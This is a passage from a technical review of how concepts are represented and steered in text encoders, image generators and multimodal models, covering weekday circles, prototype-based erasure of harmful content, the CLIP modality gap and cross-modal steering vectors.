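A linear test can still identify any single day, because each day lies farther in its own direction from the centre of the circle than any other day does. But no single direction leads from each day to the next. With seven evenly spaced days, the straight line from Monday to Thursday passes close to the centre, far from Tuesday and Wednesday.

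Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B also use the circle. Engels and colleagues gave them sums such as "Two days from Monday is", and Mistral answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 29. Moving the activation to another day's position on the circle changed the answer accordingly. In the early layers, this worked almost as well as replacing the whole layer's activation. Engels and colleagues still count the circle as linear in a broader sense because it lies in a plane, which takes two directions to describe instead of one.

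Even if the activations for the seven weekdays lie on a circle, the points between them may not mean anything. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) fitted smooth curves through the average activations for concepts such as weekdays, and moving along the weekday curve changed the model's output smoothly. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) point out that this experiment intervened close to the model's output. When they instead moved the activation near the start of Llama 3.1 8B, the output barely changed around each day but changed quickly between days.

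They also tested whether the gaps between days on the circle represent anything. If the gap between Wednesday and Thursday represented the hours of the day, moving an activation halfway across it should change the model's predicted departure time for a train, but the prediction changed by less than two minutes. A move of the same size in a direction off the circle, which they took from prompts about early and late times, shifted the prediction by one to two hours. Uncertainty between two days didn't fill the gaps either, because it moved activations towards the centre of the circle.

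Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle. They caution that weekdays are separate by nature, so continuous concepts such as colour may behave differently. Their result is still a reason to be careful with KANSteer's curves. The test on unseen stages extended each curve beyond its end, so it doesn't show that the points between fitted stages are meaningful. A more informative test would leave out a middle stage, such as wavy hair, and check whether the curve still passes through it.

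Colour is a more practical example of a circular concept, since hues run from red through green and blue back to red. *Wizmos* (Zhao, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) represents a hue $c$ between 0 and 1 as a point on the colour wheel, $(\cos 2\pi c, \sin 2\pi c)$, so the two ends of the scale meet. A small network takes this point and calculates how to change the hidden state of a word such as "rose". Another control uses two coordinates to move an object around the picture. Both act inside the generator FLUX.2 [klein], after the words have already exchanged information with the image. The results show that a nonlinear control can handle these attributes, but Zhao and colleagues chose the circle themselves, so the hue control's success doesn't show that the generator represents hue as a circle.

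### Broad concepts that take several forms

A concept may also be too broad to follow any single path, straight or curved. Violence, for example, can mean blood, a gunfight or a riot.

Suppose adding blood to a scene changes its embedding by (4, 0) and adding a gunfight changes it by (0, 4). Averaging the two gives a violence direction of (2, 2). Subtracting this average from the embedding of a bloody scene leaves a change of (2, −2), so half of the blood remains and the embedding has moved away from gunfights, even though the scene had none. Storing both changes and subtracting the one that fits the prompt would remove the blood exactly.

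Cai, Lu and colleagues use this idea in *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026). They argue that existing methods work well for narrow concepts such as Pikachu or Elon Musk but less reliably for "sexual" or "violent" content. In their examples, two earlier methods removed blood but left gunfights and riots.

Each harmful concept has 400 prompts, each paired with a matching version that leaves the concept out. Four pictures were generated from every prompt, and CLIP's image encoder turned them into vectors. Comparing each picture with all four from the matching prompt gives 16 differences per pair, or 6,400 per concept.

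Cai and colleagues grouped these differences with k-means clustering. This method starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each difference to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Each final centre is a prototype, one typical way the concept changes a picture. They used 16 prototypes for harmful concepts, two for cartoon characters and one for an artist's style.

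To use a prototype with a text-to-image generator, the method trains a short sequence of artificial token vectors until CLIP's text encoder gives it an end-token embedding that points the same way as the prototype. For each prompt, the method selects the most similar prototype and, if it is similar enough, steers the image away from that prototype at every generation step.

On I2P, the share of Stable Diffusion 1.4 pictures that were inappropriate fell from 35.6% to 5.2%. The next-best method, TRCE, which changes the generator's weights, came close at 5.7% and did better on shocking content and illegal activity.

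Varying the number of prototypes provides more relevant evidence. As the number rose from 1 to 16, the method removed more sexual and shocking content, but the pictures matched their prompts less well. With more than 16, the match mostly recovered and removal stayed strong. This supports the claim that one direction is too few. But with more prototypes, a prompt is more likely to be similar enough to one of them to trigger the method, so part of the improvement may come from intervening more often. A fair comparison would adjust the similarity threshold so that every version intervened on the same share of prompts.

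Even an ordinary word can cover things that look different. In *ELROND*, Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2026) generated many pictures from one prompt and calculated how a word's embedding would have to change to turn one picture into another. They found several directions of variation for a single word. For "elf", one direction might lead to Christmas helpers and another to armoured warriors. Removing elves along a single direction could therefore miss some of them.

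### Where to control an object or a style

The best place to intervene may also depend on the concept. In FLUX.1, *SHIFT* (Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov, 2026) computes separate directions for CLIP's pooled embedding, which influences the whole picture, and for the generator's text stream, the word vectors that the generator keeps updating as it makes the picture. For Snoopy, it uses 20 pairs of prompts, one with the character and one without. SHIFT subtracts more when the prompt is more similar to the target concept.

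The table shows the CLIP scores of pictures from prompts about Snoopy, where a lower score means more complete removal.

| What SHIFT changed | CLIP score for Snoopy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.0 |
| Pooled embedding only | 26.5 |
| Pooled embedding and all 19 blocks that keep text and image separate | 18.7 |
| Pooled embedding and the early blocks | 21.7 |
| Pooled embedding and the late blocks | 26.2 |
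| Pooled embedding and all 19 blocks, first two of four steps | 18.8 |
| Pooled embedding and all 19 blocks, last two of four steps | 26.5 |

The text encoder may still be a good place to remove objects, even though changing the pooled embedding had little effect. FLUX.1 gets its word-by-word information from T5, and SHIFT doesn't alter T5's output. Changing the early blocks, which are closest to that output, was also much more effective than changing the late ones. BLOCK successfully removed objects at the layer just after the text encoder. Together, these results suggest that the encoder's word vectors are a good target, unlike the pooled embedding.

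The direction for Snoopy also worked when prompts didn't name the character. For "Charlie Brown's dog", the CLIP score fell from 24.6 to 17.0. Details such as glasses and smiles were harder to remove. At the strongest setting tested, glasses still appeared in 52% of pictures, down from 93%, and smiles in 47%, down from 72%. The rest of the picture also changed considerably.

For styles, SHIFT steered both places at once. GPT-4o recognised Van Gogh's style in 20% of FLUX.1-schnell pictures, down from 80%, while accuracy for four other artists fell only from 85% to 81%. For the contemporary artist Kelly McKernan, recognition fell from 88% to 30%, and accuracy for the other styles from 86% to 75%. A style affects the whole picture, so the pooled embedding might matter more for Van Gogh than for Snoopy, but Konovalova and colleagues didn't test the two places separately for styles.

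SHIFT's results on harmful content complicate the case for prototypes, because they suggest that a single direction can remove much of a broad concept. SHIFT used one direction per category in each block and reduced the share of inappropriate I2P pictures on FLUX.1-schnell from 41% to 14%. The directions for different harms were also similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.89. This may be partly because Konovalova and colleagues made the prompts by adding a word such as "hate" or "violence" to the end of the same 135 phrases. The 14% can't be compared directly with Cai and colleagues' 5%, because the two studies used different generators and different rules for counting a picture as inappropriate.

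### When a straight direction is enough

Straight directions need much less preparation than the alternatives. SHIFT takes about eight minutes to prepare a concept from 20 pairs of prompts, most of it spent loading data and training classifiers. KANSteer learned each curve from 800 random seeds with five pictures per seed, and someone first has to decide what the five stages are, though many concepts, including most people and objects, have no obvious stages.

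The shape of a concept's path hardly matters for deciding whether the concept is present. Konovalova and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the average of the generator's text vectors. The average AUC across eight concepts and 19 blocks was 0.951, and for Snoopy it was 1.00 in every block. The classifiers' directions again worked poorly for editing. In a variant of SHIFT that intervenes after the attention step, using the classifier's direction lowered the Snoopy score only to 23.9, while subtracting the average difference at each token position lowered it to 15.9.

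A straight line also approximates a curve well over a short distance. Butt and colleagues found that the nonlinear part of the curve for hair reached 25% over the full range from straight to coily, but was much smaller over short sections. A single direction may therefore be enough to make hair slightly wavier, if it is computed from nearby stages instead of the two extremes.

| Type of concept | Evidence for a straight direction | Evidence against it, or missing |
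|---|---|---|
| Binary, such as whether Snoopy is present | Linear classifiers work well in Konovalova and colleagues' tests, and 20 pairs of prompts are enough to remove most of the character | The best direction for detection can be a poor one for removal |
| Graded, such as smiling or curly hair | Ekin and Gandelsman get gradual changes from the text encoder's output | Butt and colleagues get better intermediate stages from a curve, but inside the image generator |
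| Broad, such as violence | One direction per harm removes much of the content in SHIFT | Cai and colleagues remove more with several prototypes than with one; nobody has run this comparison inside AEIOU's attention heads |
| Relational, such as the order of weekdays or an object's position | A linear test can identify each day separately | Engels and colleagues find a circle in language models, and Zhao and colleagues use two coordinates for position; neither result comes from CLIP or T5 |

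## Concepts shared between text and images in multimodal models

Because CLIP has an image encoder as well as a text encoder, Wang and colleagues suggest that AEIOU could be adapted to check generated images as well as prompts. They didn't test this. The simplest version would repeat the procedure on the image encoder, using labelled images instead of labelled prompts. A more ambitious version would use a direction learned from prompts to check images, which works only if text and images share that direction.

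In CLIP, the second version can't work head by head. The text encoder of CLIP-L has 144 attention heads and its image encoder has 384, and no head in one corresponds to a head in the other. The two encoders' vectors become comparable only at the end, when each encoder projects its output into a shared space.

### Reading concepts from CLIP's image encoder

Applying AEIOU to images looks feasible because the image encoder has a counterpart to the end token, called the class token. It gathers information from all regions of the image, and its final vector becomes the image's embedding. Gandelsman and colleagues found the specialised heads described earlier by projecting each head's contribution to the class token into the shared space and comparing it with text.

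The TEXTSPAN algorithm records an attention head's outputs for many pictures and compares them with a large pool of descriptions. It picks the description whose vector accounts for the most variation in the outputs, removes that vector's component from the outputs and the remaining descriptions, and repeats. One head's first results were "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle" and "An oval", so it seems to specialise in shapes. Another's included "Photo captured in the Arizona desert" and "Picture taken in Alberta, Canada".

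TEXTSPAN starts with a head and finds words that describe it, whereas AEIOU starts with a concept and finds a direction for it in every head. A head might therefore separate explicit pictures from harmless ones even if TEXTSPAN never labelled it with nudity, especially if few of the pictures TEXTSPAN used contained nudity. A detector should also include the early layers, because they affect the output through later layers even though their direct effect is small.

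Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, work with the finished embedding instead. They write a picture's embedding as a sum of a few word embeddings. Their vocabulary consists of 10,000 words and 5,000 two-word phrases that are common in the captions of LAION-400M, a large collection of web images. If the columns of $C$ are the vectors of these concepts and $z$ is the picture's embedding, SpLiCE looks for the weights $w$ that minimise

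$$\lVert Cw - z\rVert^2 + 2\lambda \lVert w\rVert_1, \qquad w \ge 0$$

The first term favours an accurate sum. The second penalises the total weight, so a concept gets a nonzero weight only if it improves the match enough to outweigh the penalty. Most weights therefore end up at zero, and the decompositions typically used 5 to 20 concepts. Each concept has a name from the start, unlike the features of a sparse autoencoder.

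Adding concepts makes sense only if CLIP's embeddings behave roughly like sums. To check this, Bhalla and colleagues put two pictures in opposite corners of a blank canvas and tried to rebuild the combined embedding from the two separate ones. The best weights were between 0.42 and 0.48, close to a simple average, and the rebuilt vector had a cosine similarity of about 0.76 with the real one. For two captions joined together, the similarity was 0.88. These figures overstate the fit, because even the CLIP embeddings of two unrelated images, or two unrelated captions, tend to have positive similarity.

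SpLiCE keeps most of the information a classifier needs. On photographs of celebrities, CLIP recognised glasses with 91% accuracy from the original embeddings and 88% from the decompositions. But on general measures of similarity, the rebuilt embeddings were often no closer to the originals than ones built from random vectors. Bhalla and colleagues think the missing information is non-semantic, such as incidental details of the picture. Some of a concept could also remain in that missing information after someone tries to remove it.

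The editing test set the weights for "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero. Accuracy at recognising glasses fell from 88% to 69%, while accuracy at recognising gender fell only from 97% to 96%. With a trained linear classifier, accuracy fell from 88% to 59% for glasses and from 89% to 85% for gender. The edit was selective, though gender is easy to preserve because it has little to do with glasses. Sunglasses, goggles or masks would be a harder test. The experiment also changes only what a classifier can detect in an embedding and doesn't generate a new image.

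SpLiCE can't detect NSFW content without changes, because Bhalla and colleagues removed NSFW captions before choosing the vocabulary. Users can add concepts, and the method already detects some related ones. In CIFAR100, a standard set of small labelled pictures, "bra" and "swimwear" were among the ten most common concepts in the class "woman". A manual check found that at least 70 of the 600 pictures in that class showed women in bikinis or underwear, or partly undressed.

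### The gap between text and image vectors

CLIP's image and text embeddings lie in completely separate regions of their shared space, even though training is supposed to bring matching ones together. *Mind the Gap* (2022) describes this "modality gap", which makes it harder to reuse a direction from text on images.

Suppose each embedding had only two numbers. A happy sentence is at (1, 5), a sad sentence at (−1, 5), a happy picture at (1, −5) and a sad picture at (−1, −5). The happy picture is 2 units from the sad picture but 10 units from the happy sentence. The direction from sad to happy is (2, 0) for both sentences and pictures.

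A detector needs a suitable threshold as well as a shared direction. Suppose the direction learned from sentences were (2, 1) instead. Multiplying matching numbers and adding the results gives 7 for the happy sentence and 3 for the sad one, so a threshold of 5 separates them. The happy picture gets −3 and the sad picture −7. The happy picture still scores higher, but both scores are below 5, so the detector would call both pictures sad. An NSFW detector trained on prompts could fail on pictures in the same way, and it would need at least a few labelled pictures to set a new threshold.

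SpLiCE has the same problem, because no sum of sentence vectors with positive weights can turn the second number from 5 into −5. Bhalla and colleagues therefore subtract the average picture from every picture and the average concept from every concept. In the example, this moves both the happy sentence and the happy picture to (1, 0). Without this step, their results were worse on every measure they tried.

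*Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) finds that, in real embeddings, the difference between the text and image averages accounts for most of the gap between the two groups, but not for all the differences between their distributions. A direction from text may therefore point somewhat the wrong way in images even after centring, which subtracts each group's average.

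Researchers disagree about why the gap exists. *Mind the Gap* attributes it to each encoder confining its outputs to a different narrow cone even before training, and finds that CLIP's training objective preserves the separation. *Two Effects, One Trigger* (2024) disputes this because a gap also appears when the embeddings start without one. It traces the gap to a few dimensions and says the main cause is an imbalance of information, since a caption usually leaves out much of what its picture contains. According to *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026), there is still no mechanistic explanation.

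### Directions that work on both text and images

The best evidence for shared directions comes from unified multimodal models, which generate both text and images with the same weights. The relevant ones turn an image into a sequence of tokens, so one network can predict the next image token the same way it predicts the next word. In *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) tested whether a direction found in one kind of token also steers the other.

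The study used three multimodal models (UniAR, Emu3.5 and Liquid) and eight concepts: emotion, age, cleanness, chaos, size, depth, left versus right, and colour. Each concept had 100 pairs of sentences, such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad", and 100 pairs of pictures. The researchers made each pair of pictures by editing a neutral picture in both directions, for example by giving the same person a happy and a sad face. They inspected every pair and redid the failed edits, which were fewer than 5% of the total.

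At each layer, the steering vector is the average difference between the two sides of the pairs. For sentences, Zeng and colleagues took the hidden state at the last word, and for pictures the average over all image tokens. They scaled the vector to length 1 and added a multiple of it to the hidden states of every token the model generated:

$$h'_l = h_l + \alpha\,\hat{v}_l$$

When the model was writing text, they also added it to the prompt words that named the subject. They steered four neighbouring layers at a time, a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the model. In Emu3.5, which has twice as many layers, they steered eight at a time.

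The language model Gemini 3.7 Flash then compared the steered and unsteered results for 20 neutral scenes per concept and picked the one that was, for example, happier. Ties counted as failures. Zeng and colleagues averaged each vector's success rate over all steering strengths, then divided the transferred vector's average by that of a vector from the same medium. They call this ratio recovery. If vectors from pictures succeeded 80% of the time when applied to pictures, and vectors from sentences succeeded 60% of the time on the same task, recovery would be 0.75.

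The judge agreed with human raters reasonably well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.62. Kappa is 0 when two raters agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 when they always agree. If they would agree 50% of the time by chance, a kappa of 0.62 means they agreed 81% of the time. At this level of agreement, small differences between concepts are not reliable.

At UniAR's middle layers, transferred vectors recovered 84% of the effect on images and 74% of the effect on text. The table gives recovery for each concept, averaged over the three models and the three ranges of layers.

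| Concept | From text to images | From images to text |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Colour | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Depth | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Chaos | 1.06 | 0.70 |
| Cleanness | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| Age | 1.45 | 0.60 |
| Size | 1.12 | 0.32 |
| Left or right | 0.08 | 0.01 |

A recovery above 100% doesn't necessarily mean strong transfer. Text vectors recovered 110% of the effect on images in Emu3.5 and 120% in Liquid, but mainly because picture vectors worked badly in those models. At the middle layers, picture vectors succeeded only about 44% of the time, compared with 83% in UniAR. Multiplying these success rates by the recovery figures suggests that text vectors succeeded about half the time in Emu3.5 and Liquid and about 70% of the time in UniAR. UniAR probably has the strongest transfer of the three, even though its recovery is the lowest.

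Left versus right failed because most vectors for it didn't work even in the medium they came from. The method adds the same vector to every image token, which seems a poor way to move an object to one side.

Steering also reduced quality, especially in text. At the strength where the concept appeared most often, the text lost about a quarter of its fluency, and it became incoherent at higher strengths. Images kept about 90% of their coherence at a strength that produced most of the possible effect.

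The study revises an earlier finding by Wang and Li (2026). As Zeng and colleagues describe it, vectors from text transferred well to images, but vectors from images had little effect on text. Wang and Li mostly used BAGEL, a model with separate weights for generating language and images, and measured short answers instead of free text. The new results show that transfer from images to text is possible but still harder, since no concept in the table transferred better in that direction.

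Training experiments show a similar imbalance. *Where a New Concept Must Enter* (2026) reports that a model trained only to caption a new concept could also draw it, but one trained only to draw the concept could pick its name from a list and couldn't produce the name itself. Kang et al. (2026) found that improvements in understanding images and in generating them consistently carried over to each other only in models that share the whole network and use one visual encoder for both tasks. UniAR's stronger results may have a similar explanation, because its image tokens come from a vision encoder aligned with language, while those of Emu3.5 and Liquid are designed to reproduce pixels.

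### Similar effects from different vectors

Zeng and colleagues also investigated why transfer works. In UniAR's middle layers, the average happy picture was more than ten times closer to the average sad picture than to the average happy sentence. But the directions from sad to happy in text and in images had a cosine similarity of 0.47, far above the 0.03 or so expected from random directions. As in the two-number example, text and images occupy separate regions, but the differences within those regions are partly parallel.

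With a similarity of 0.47, a text vector of length 1 has a component of only 0.47 along the image vector and a larger one, 0.88, at right angles to it. The small component along the image vector may be why transferred vectors needed larger strengths, and the perpendicular component could change other things in the picture.

Similar directions also can't fully explain the transfer from text to images. In Emu3.5, the text and image vectors were almost unrelated for every concept except colour, yet text vectors still steered its images. Across all three models, the correlation between similarity and recovery was only moderate (0.38). Two different vectors may have the same effect because later layers process them similarly, so a low cosine similarity doesn't rule out transfer.

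Some vectors had side effects. A vector for the difference between English and French sentences with the same meaning added mansard roofs, Art Nouveau posters and a vintage car to UniAR's pictures, and made people look more feminine. A vector for formal language put people in more formal clothes. In the other direction, a vector for low image resolution made the model write shorter texts, mention blurriness and express confusion.

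These examples show that the model connects language with visual style, so an attempt to remove one concept may also change others. The sentence pairs differed only in language, yet the resulting vector also changed the buildings and people in the images. Zeng and colleagues used their judge only to check whether the intended concept had changed, so the study doesn't show how often the eight main vectors changed other concepts. It also includes no harmful content, named person or artist's style. Zeng and colleagues think that a steering method that makes a model's text safer should also make its images safer, and their procedure could test this with an NSFW direction.

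In *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Gan, Fu and colleagues use vectors from text-only language models to improve how multimodal versions of the same models interpret pictures. Training on both text and images from the beginning doesn't guarantee closer representations. *The Narrow Gate* finds that models trained this way keep image and text embeddings further apart than models adapted from a language model.

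### Features that respond to both words and pictures

A steering vector can combine many features, so its transfer between text and images doesn't show whether individual features respond to both. Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026) looked for such features in LLaVA-NeXT-8B, a model that answers questions about pictures, in *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*. They used an existing sparse autoencoder with 131,072 features, trained on the model's 24th layer, and examined the first 5,000.

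Their data came from the first 15% of the LLaVA-NeXT dataset, where each example has a picture, a question and an answer. For each feature, they selected the five examples in which the picture activated it most and the five in which the text activated it most. A larger version of LLaVA then proposed one name for what the pictures had in common and another for what the texts had in common. They counted a feature as multimodal if the two names had a cosine similarity above 0.8 when measured with both CLIP and ALIGN, a similar model.

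By this rule, 132 features were multimodal, 470 visual and 2,291 textual. The rest had no clear concept. Multimodal features made up 4.6% of those with a clear concept, or 2.6% of all 5,000. One multimodal feature responded to pictures of breakfast and to words such as "eggs" and "bacon".

The percentage depends heavily on the threshold. A threshold of 0.7 would have given 223 multimodal features (7.7% of the named features), and 0.9 only 23 (0.8%). The procedure may also make the two names more alike than they should be, because the model that named the pictures also saw the questions and answers. On a second dataset, based on COCO, only 9 of the first 1,000 features were multimodal, compared with 19 in the main data.

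A feature can count as textual even if its subject is visual. One textual feature, "black and white photography", is active on the words "black" and "and" in sentences about old photographs. It may respond to the phrase rather than to the look of such photographs, or the pictures that activate it may have been too varied for the larger model to label.

The small share is consistent with Zeng and colleagues' results, because a shared direction can be spread over several features and the two studies used different models and concepts. In *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) observed that standard autoencoders may also split visual concepts, and that one concept often covers disconnected patches of a picture. Their version groups neighbouring and related patches during training and encourages each group to use the same features,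 which improved the match between features and meaningful regions by 6% on average.

Lanza and colleagues also forced one feature of each kind to about 20 times its normal activation while the model told a story about a person. The multimodal feature seemed to change the story most. The test used three features and one instruction, so it is only an illustration. The model also can't generate pictures.

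### Finding one concept among thousands of features

Naming features one by one is slow. Lanza and colleagues' complete procedure took about 30 hours for 5,000 features on two high-end graphics processors, so naming all 131,072 could take about a month. Someone who wants to remove horses would rather start with the word "horse" and search for any features that represent it.

Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, makes this search much more efficient. The method works on autoencoder features inside the generator SDXL-Turbo, not in its text encoder. It generates pictures of a target object and uses a segmentation model to mark where the object appears in each one. It then ranks the features by how much larger their share of the total activation is on that object than on others.

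To decide how many features to keep, ESSI trains linear classifiers to distinguish the object from its background. It keeps the smallest number of top-ranked features that reach 95% of the accuracy possible with all of them, up to a limit of 64. It finds this number by binary search, which requires only about six or seven classifiers.

ESSI sets the strength of removal without generating more pictures. It chooses the weakest edit after which a second classifier, which reads the original activations, detects the object in at most 5% of the places where it did before. Baker compared this with trying several strengths and choosing the one that gave the best pictures. The table includes SAeUron, an earlier method that searches for both the features and the strength by generating pictures. The figures are averages over 20 kinds of object.

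| Method | Target object no longer recognised | Other objects still recognised | Operations per concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESSI, automatic strength | 67.6% | 99.0% | 28 trillion |
| ESSI, strength chosen from pictures | 82.7% | 99.5% | 31,000 trillion |
| SAeUron | 93.7% | 98.3% | 250,000 trillion |

ESSI takes about 9,000 times less computation than SAeUron to find features, but SAeUron removes objects more reliably. Choosing ESSI's strength from pictures reduces the difference in computation to about eightfold.

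When the edit strength was set automatically, the classifier almost never found the object at the edited layer, but the object was still recognisable in about a third of the finished pictures. Baker points out that later layers and the prompt itself can restore it.

Baker also used the same features to insert objects into other pictures. When strengths were chosen from pictures, ESSI scored highest of the five methods on a measure that compares the change in the inserted object's score with the changes for other objects. This is stronger evidence than removal alone that the features represent the object, because damaging part of a picture can also make an object unrecognisable.

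ESSI's search could be adapted to a text encoder by comparing the tokens that describe a concept with the other tokens in the same prompts. The adapted search would still work only if the autoencoder had learned the concept, and Baker tested only common objects, such as horses, birds and sandwiches.

### Generators with a language model as text encoder

Many recent image generators use a language model as their main text encoder. FLUX.2 Klein, for example, uses Qwen3. Others, such as Qwen-Image-2512, use Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model that can also process images.

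There is little evidence on concepts in such encoders. *InGuard*'s classifiers use only the encoders' averaged output and don't isolate a direction. *No Safe Dose* subtracted a direction from T5-Gemma's output, but this didn't reduce the number of unsafe pictures. *SafeGuider* (2025) reports that the end-token patterns distinguishing safe from unsafe prompts also appear in OpenCLIP and T5, but this doesn't extend to language models such as Qwen3.

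Liao and colleagues' autoencoder comes closer, because they trained it on the hidden states of Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a version of the model that Qwen-Image-2512 uses. But they studied the Qwen model as one that interprets pictures, and didn't connect it to an image generator. None of these studies finds a concept in the hidden states of a language-model encoder, changes it there and measures the effect on the generated pictures. It is therefore unknown whether AEIOU's directions, or the autoencoder methods developed for CLIP, would work in generators that use such encoders.

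Encoders such as Qwen2.5-VL would also be better than CLIP for testing Wang and colleagues' original suggestion. The same layers and attention heads process both prompts and pictures, so each head could have one NSFW direction for both. A test would compute the directions from matched pairs of prompts, then use them to score matched pairs of explicit and harmless pictures, using a separate threshold for pictures. If the text directions separated the pictures nearly as well as directions learned from pictures did, the encoder could check the prompt before generation and the finished picture afterwards.
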